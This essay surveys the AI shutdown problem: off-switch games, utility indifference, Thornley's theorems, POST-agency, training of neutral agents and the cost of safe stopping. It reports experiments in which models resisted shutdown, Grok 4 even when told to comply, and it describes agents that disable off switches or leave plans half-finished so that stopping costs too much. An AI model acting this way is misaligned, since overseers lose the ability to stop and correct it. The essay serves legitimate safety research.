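The human may also know less than the robot, a case that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines. Suppose the robot has seen proof that its plan is worth 50 but can't show it to the human, who thinks the plan has a 60% chance of losing 60 and a 40% chance of gaining 50. The human expects an average loss of 16 and would press the off switch. A robot that wants exactly what the human wants would then gain 50 by disabling the switch. This could easily arise late in a long project, when the agent has seen far more of the evidence than its overseer.

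The game also allows only one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn about *U* in other ways, it might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out the most basic limitation, which is that the robot must already be trying to do what is good for the human. Building such a robot is a hard unsolved problem, and an off switch matters most when designers have failed to solve it.

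### Making an agent indifferent

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent accept shutdown without relying on its good intentions. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the button press, builds only agents that behave the same way, and otherwise pursues its goal well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their broader conditions for corrigibility, which include that an agent should avoid deceiving its programmers and tend to repair broken safety measures.

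The *utility indifference* proposal adds a correcting term to the agent's goal. Suppose an agent expects 30 units of utility from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. It would give up almost 30 units to prevent a shutdown that was otherwise certain. If its designers add 30 to the value of shutting down, it gains nothing by preventing shutdown. If they add 40, it has a reason to shut itself down. The correction therefore has to be updated exactly as the agent's expectations change.

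Even a perfect correction leaves the agent only indifferent to being stopped. It will cut the cable to its off switch if that lets it collect one extra coin, and it has no reason to spend anything on repairing a broken switch.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward that an agent maximises can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a broad class of environments. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes one alternative, ranking the agent's goals in strict order so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. An agent that ranked deference highest would not cut the cable, however many coins it could gain by doing so.

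### Why ordinary preferences lead to resistance

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can influence whether their shutdown button is pressed. The first is that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Suppose staying on is worth 10 and shutting down 0, and the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone but 10% if it interferes. The expected value is 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for interfering, so an agent that maximises expected value would interfere.

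An agent could avoid this by having no preference either way, but the second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. According to the third, patient agents will accept losses early to influence the button later, and more patient agents will accept larger losses. In the example, interfering is worth up to 4 if the press could come immediately. If the press is ten steps away and the agent values each step at 90% of the one before, it would give up as much as 1.4 now to interfere. At 99%, it would give up as much as 3.6. An agent also needs patience to carry out long plans, so making it more patient for that purpose strengthens its motive to resist.

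An agent that never manipulates the button must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. Some of these are standard requirements of rational choice, such as transitive preferences. Another is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences.

Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thorstad concludes that the theorems don't show it is hard to shut down an agent on the verge of a catastrophe, unless one also assumes that the agent cares very little about what people want.

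This is a fair limit on what the theorems prove. But his obedient agent, like the robot in the off-switch game, has to care about human wishes, and Thornley wants a safeguard for when training has failed to produce that concern.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up a different condition, the usual assumption in decision theory that preferences are *complete*. An agent with complete preferences who compares two outcomes either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may have no preference and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, an extra £1 a year for law would make them prefer law, but it doesn't. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*.

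He wants agents to have such gaps between trajectories of different lengths, but still have preferences between trajectories of the same length. A *trajectory* is everything that happens up to shutdown. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. For example, the agent prefers three coins to two if it will shut down at noon either way, but has no preference between two coins with shutdown at noon and ten coins with shutdown in the evening.

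With some further conditions, POST implies a rule called *Neutrality+*. When two options allow the same set of possible run lengths, the agent chooses the one with the higher value of:

Σ *u*(option | length *l*), summed over the possible lengths

An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Leaving out the probabilities removes the reason to change them. Suppose an agent can spend one coin to hinder its own shutdown:

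| | Coins if shutdown is early | Coins if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Ordinary value | Neutrality+ value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 2 | 10 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Spend a coin to hinder it | 1 | 9 | 10% | 8.2 | 10 |

Only the ordinary agent spends the coin. The neutral agent still prefers three coins to two at any given length, so it has a reason to do its work well. But it is neutral only about when it is shut down, so it would cut the cable to its off switch if that earned it an extra coin at every length.

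### Training neutral agents

Researchers have tested a way to train this behaviour. An agent goes through the same small world many times without remembering earlier attempts, and earns less for a run length it has already chosen often. With *i* as the number of the attempt, its reward is:

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coins the agent collects, *m* is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *a* is the number of times it has already chosen this length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, it gets 0.9 times the basic reward for another long run and about 1.11 times for a short one. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

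*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first showed this with simple agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. Each world had a button that delayed shutdown. They scored usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run. They scored neutrality by how evenly the agent split its choices between run lengths. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

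| Type of agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network, trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are two standard training methods. An agent that chose one of two lengths about 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.75. The neural networks were also 11% and 18% more useful than ones trained with an ordinary reward, possibly because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training worlds too closely. The language model read a description of a gridworld and picked one of five courses of action, so it did not have to navigate.

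An online summary of *Towards shutdownable agents* adds a harder test in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. After training, influencing shutdown was almost never the most likely choice. However, an agent with an independent 30% chance of interfering at each opportunity would have a 97% chance of interfering at least once in ten opportunities. The results show that training can weaken the tendency to influence shutdown in a new setting, but not that it makes agents safe to rely on.

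### Is neutrality too expensive?

Thorstad argues that neutral agents incur a high *safety tax*, a loss of performance in exchange for safety. If pressing a button lets an agent collect 100 coins instead of 2, an ordinary agent always presses it. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 51 coins. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

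Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs, and that preference gives agents a reason to resist shutdown. The loss also depends on the agent deciding how long it runs. A developer who wants the 100 coins can leave it on for longer, and a neutral agent will then use the time well. The loss is harder to avoid when the agent has to look after itself, because a neutral robot would have no reason to spend effort on a repair whose only effect was to prevent a breakdown that would end its run.

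Whether the tax is justified also depends on how much agents resist shutdown without special training. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 avoided it in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still did so in 72%. In a later test at Google DeepMind, three models stopped avoiding shutdown when they were told exactly how to shut themselves down.

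Thorstad infers that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and he notes that no model was doing anything harmful. The results are also consistent with momentum, since the models had an unfinished task and were not initially told to put shutdown first. In a more realistic test, *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and gives the agent a way to check that the request is genuine. One reason agents gave for not complying was that the task took priority.

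### Half-finished plans

In the off-switch game, pressing the switch always leaves the human with 0. This makes sense before a plan begins, but stopping a half-finished plan may do harm. The table uses the same plan as before, worth +50 with probability 0.6 and −60 with probability 0.4, and varies only the harm done by stopping.

| Harm done by stopping | Value of letting an informed human decide | Value of carrying on regardless | Value added by the off switch |
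|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| 20 | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| 40 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 60 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot is willing to stop, but the human has no reason to ask it to. An agent could create this situation without interfering with the switch, by starting work on every part of a project at once. The agent would still pass any test of whether it shuts down on request.

Penalties for lost options would discourage some of this, but they work poorly for tasks with a dangerous middle stage. Suppose a surgical robot has made an incision. Under the stepwise baseline, it can walk away without penalty, because doing nothing is never penalised. If the designers fix this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, the penalty for making the incision includes the full effect of abandoning the patient afterwards, and the robot may refuse to operate. If it does operate,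 AUP then penalises it for closing the wound, because the robot's options differ depending on whether the patient lives or dies.

Some definitions of safe shutdown account for the consequences of stopping. *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved only if the expected result for the human is not negative, so a surgical robot that freezes on command would fail. According to the summary in *Corrigibility Transformation*, it also requires the agent to keep people informed enough to know when to stop it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) can meet the condition on harm by treating a shutdown as safe only when it is harmless.

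An agent that follows these definitions may need to finish something before it stops, such as closing the wound. An agent that wanted to continue could use this discretion to claim that the next safe stopping point was the end of the plan. People can limit that discretion by fixing the stopping points before work begins. Safe stopping points may make a plan slower or more expensive. In the table, reducing the harm from stopping from 40 to 0 raises the value of letting the human decide from 14 to 30, so the change is worth making if the delay and expense lower the plan's value by no more than 16.

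Even a harmless stop doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If an agent has changed 50 files and sent ten emails before someone switches it off, the files stay changed and the recipients still have the emails.
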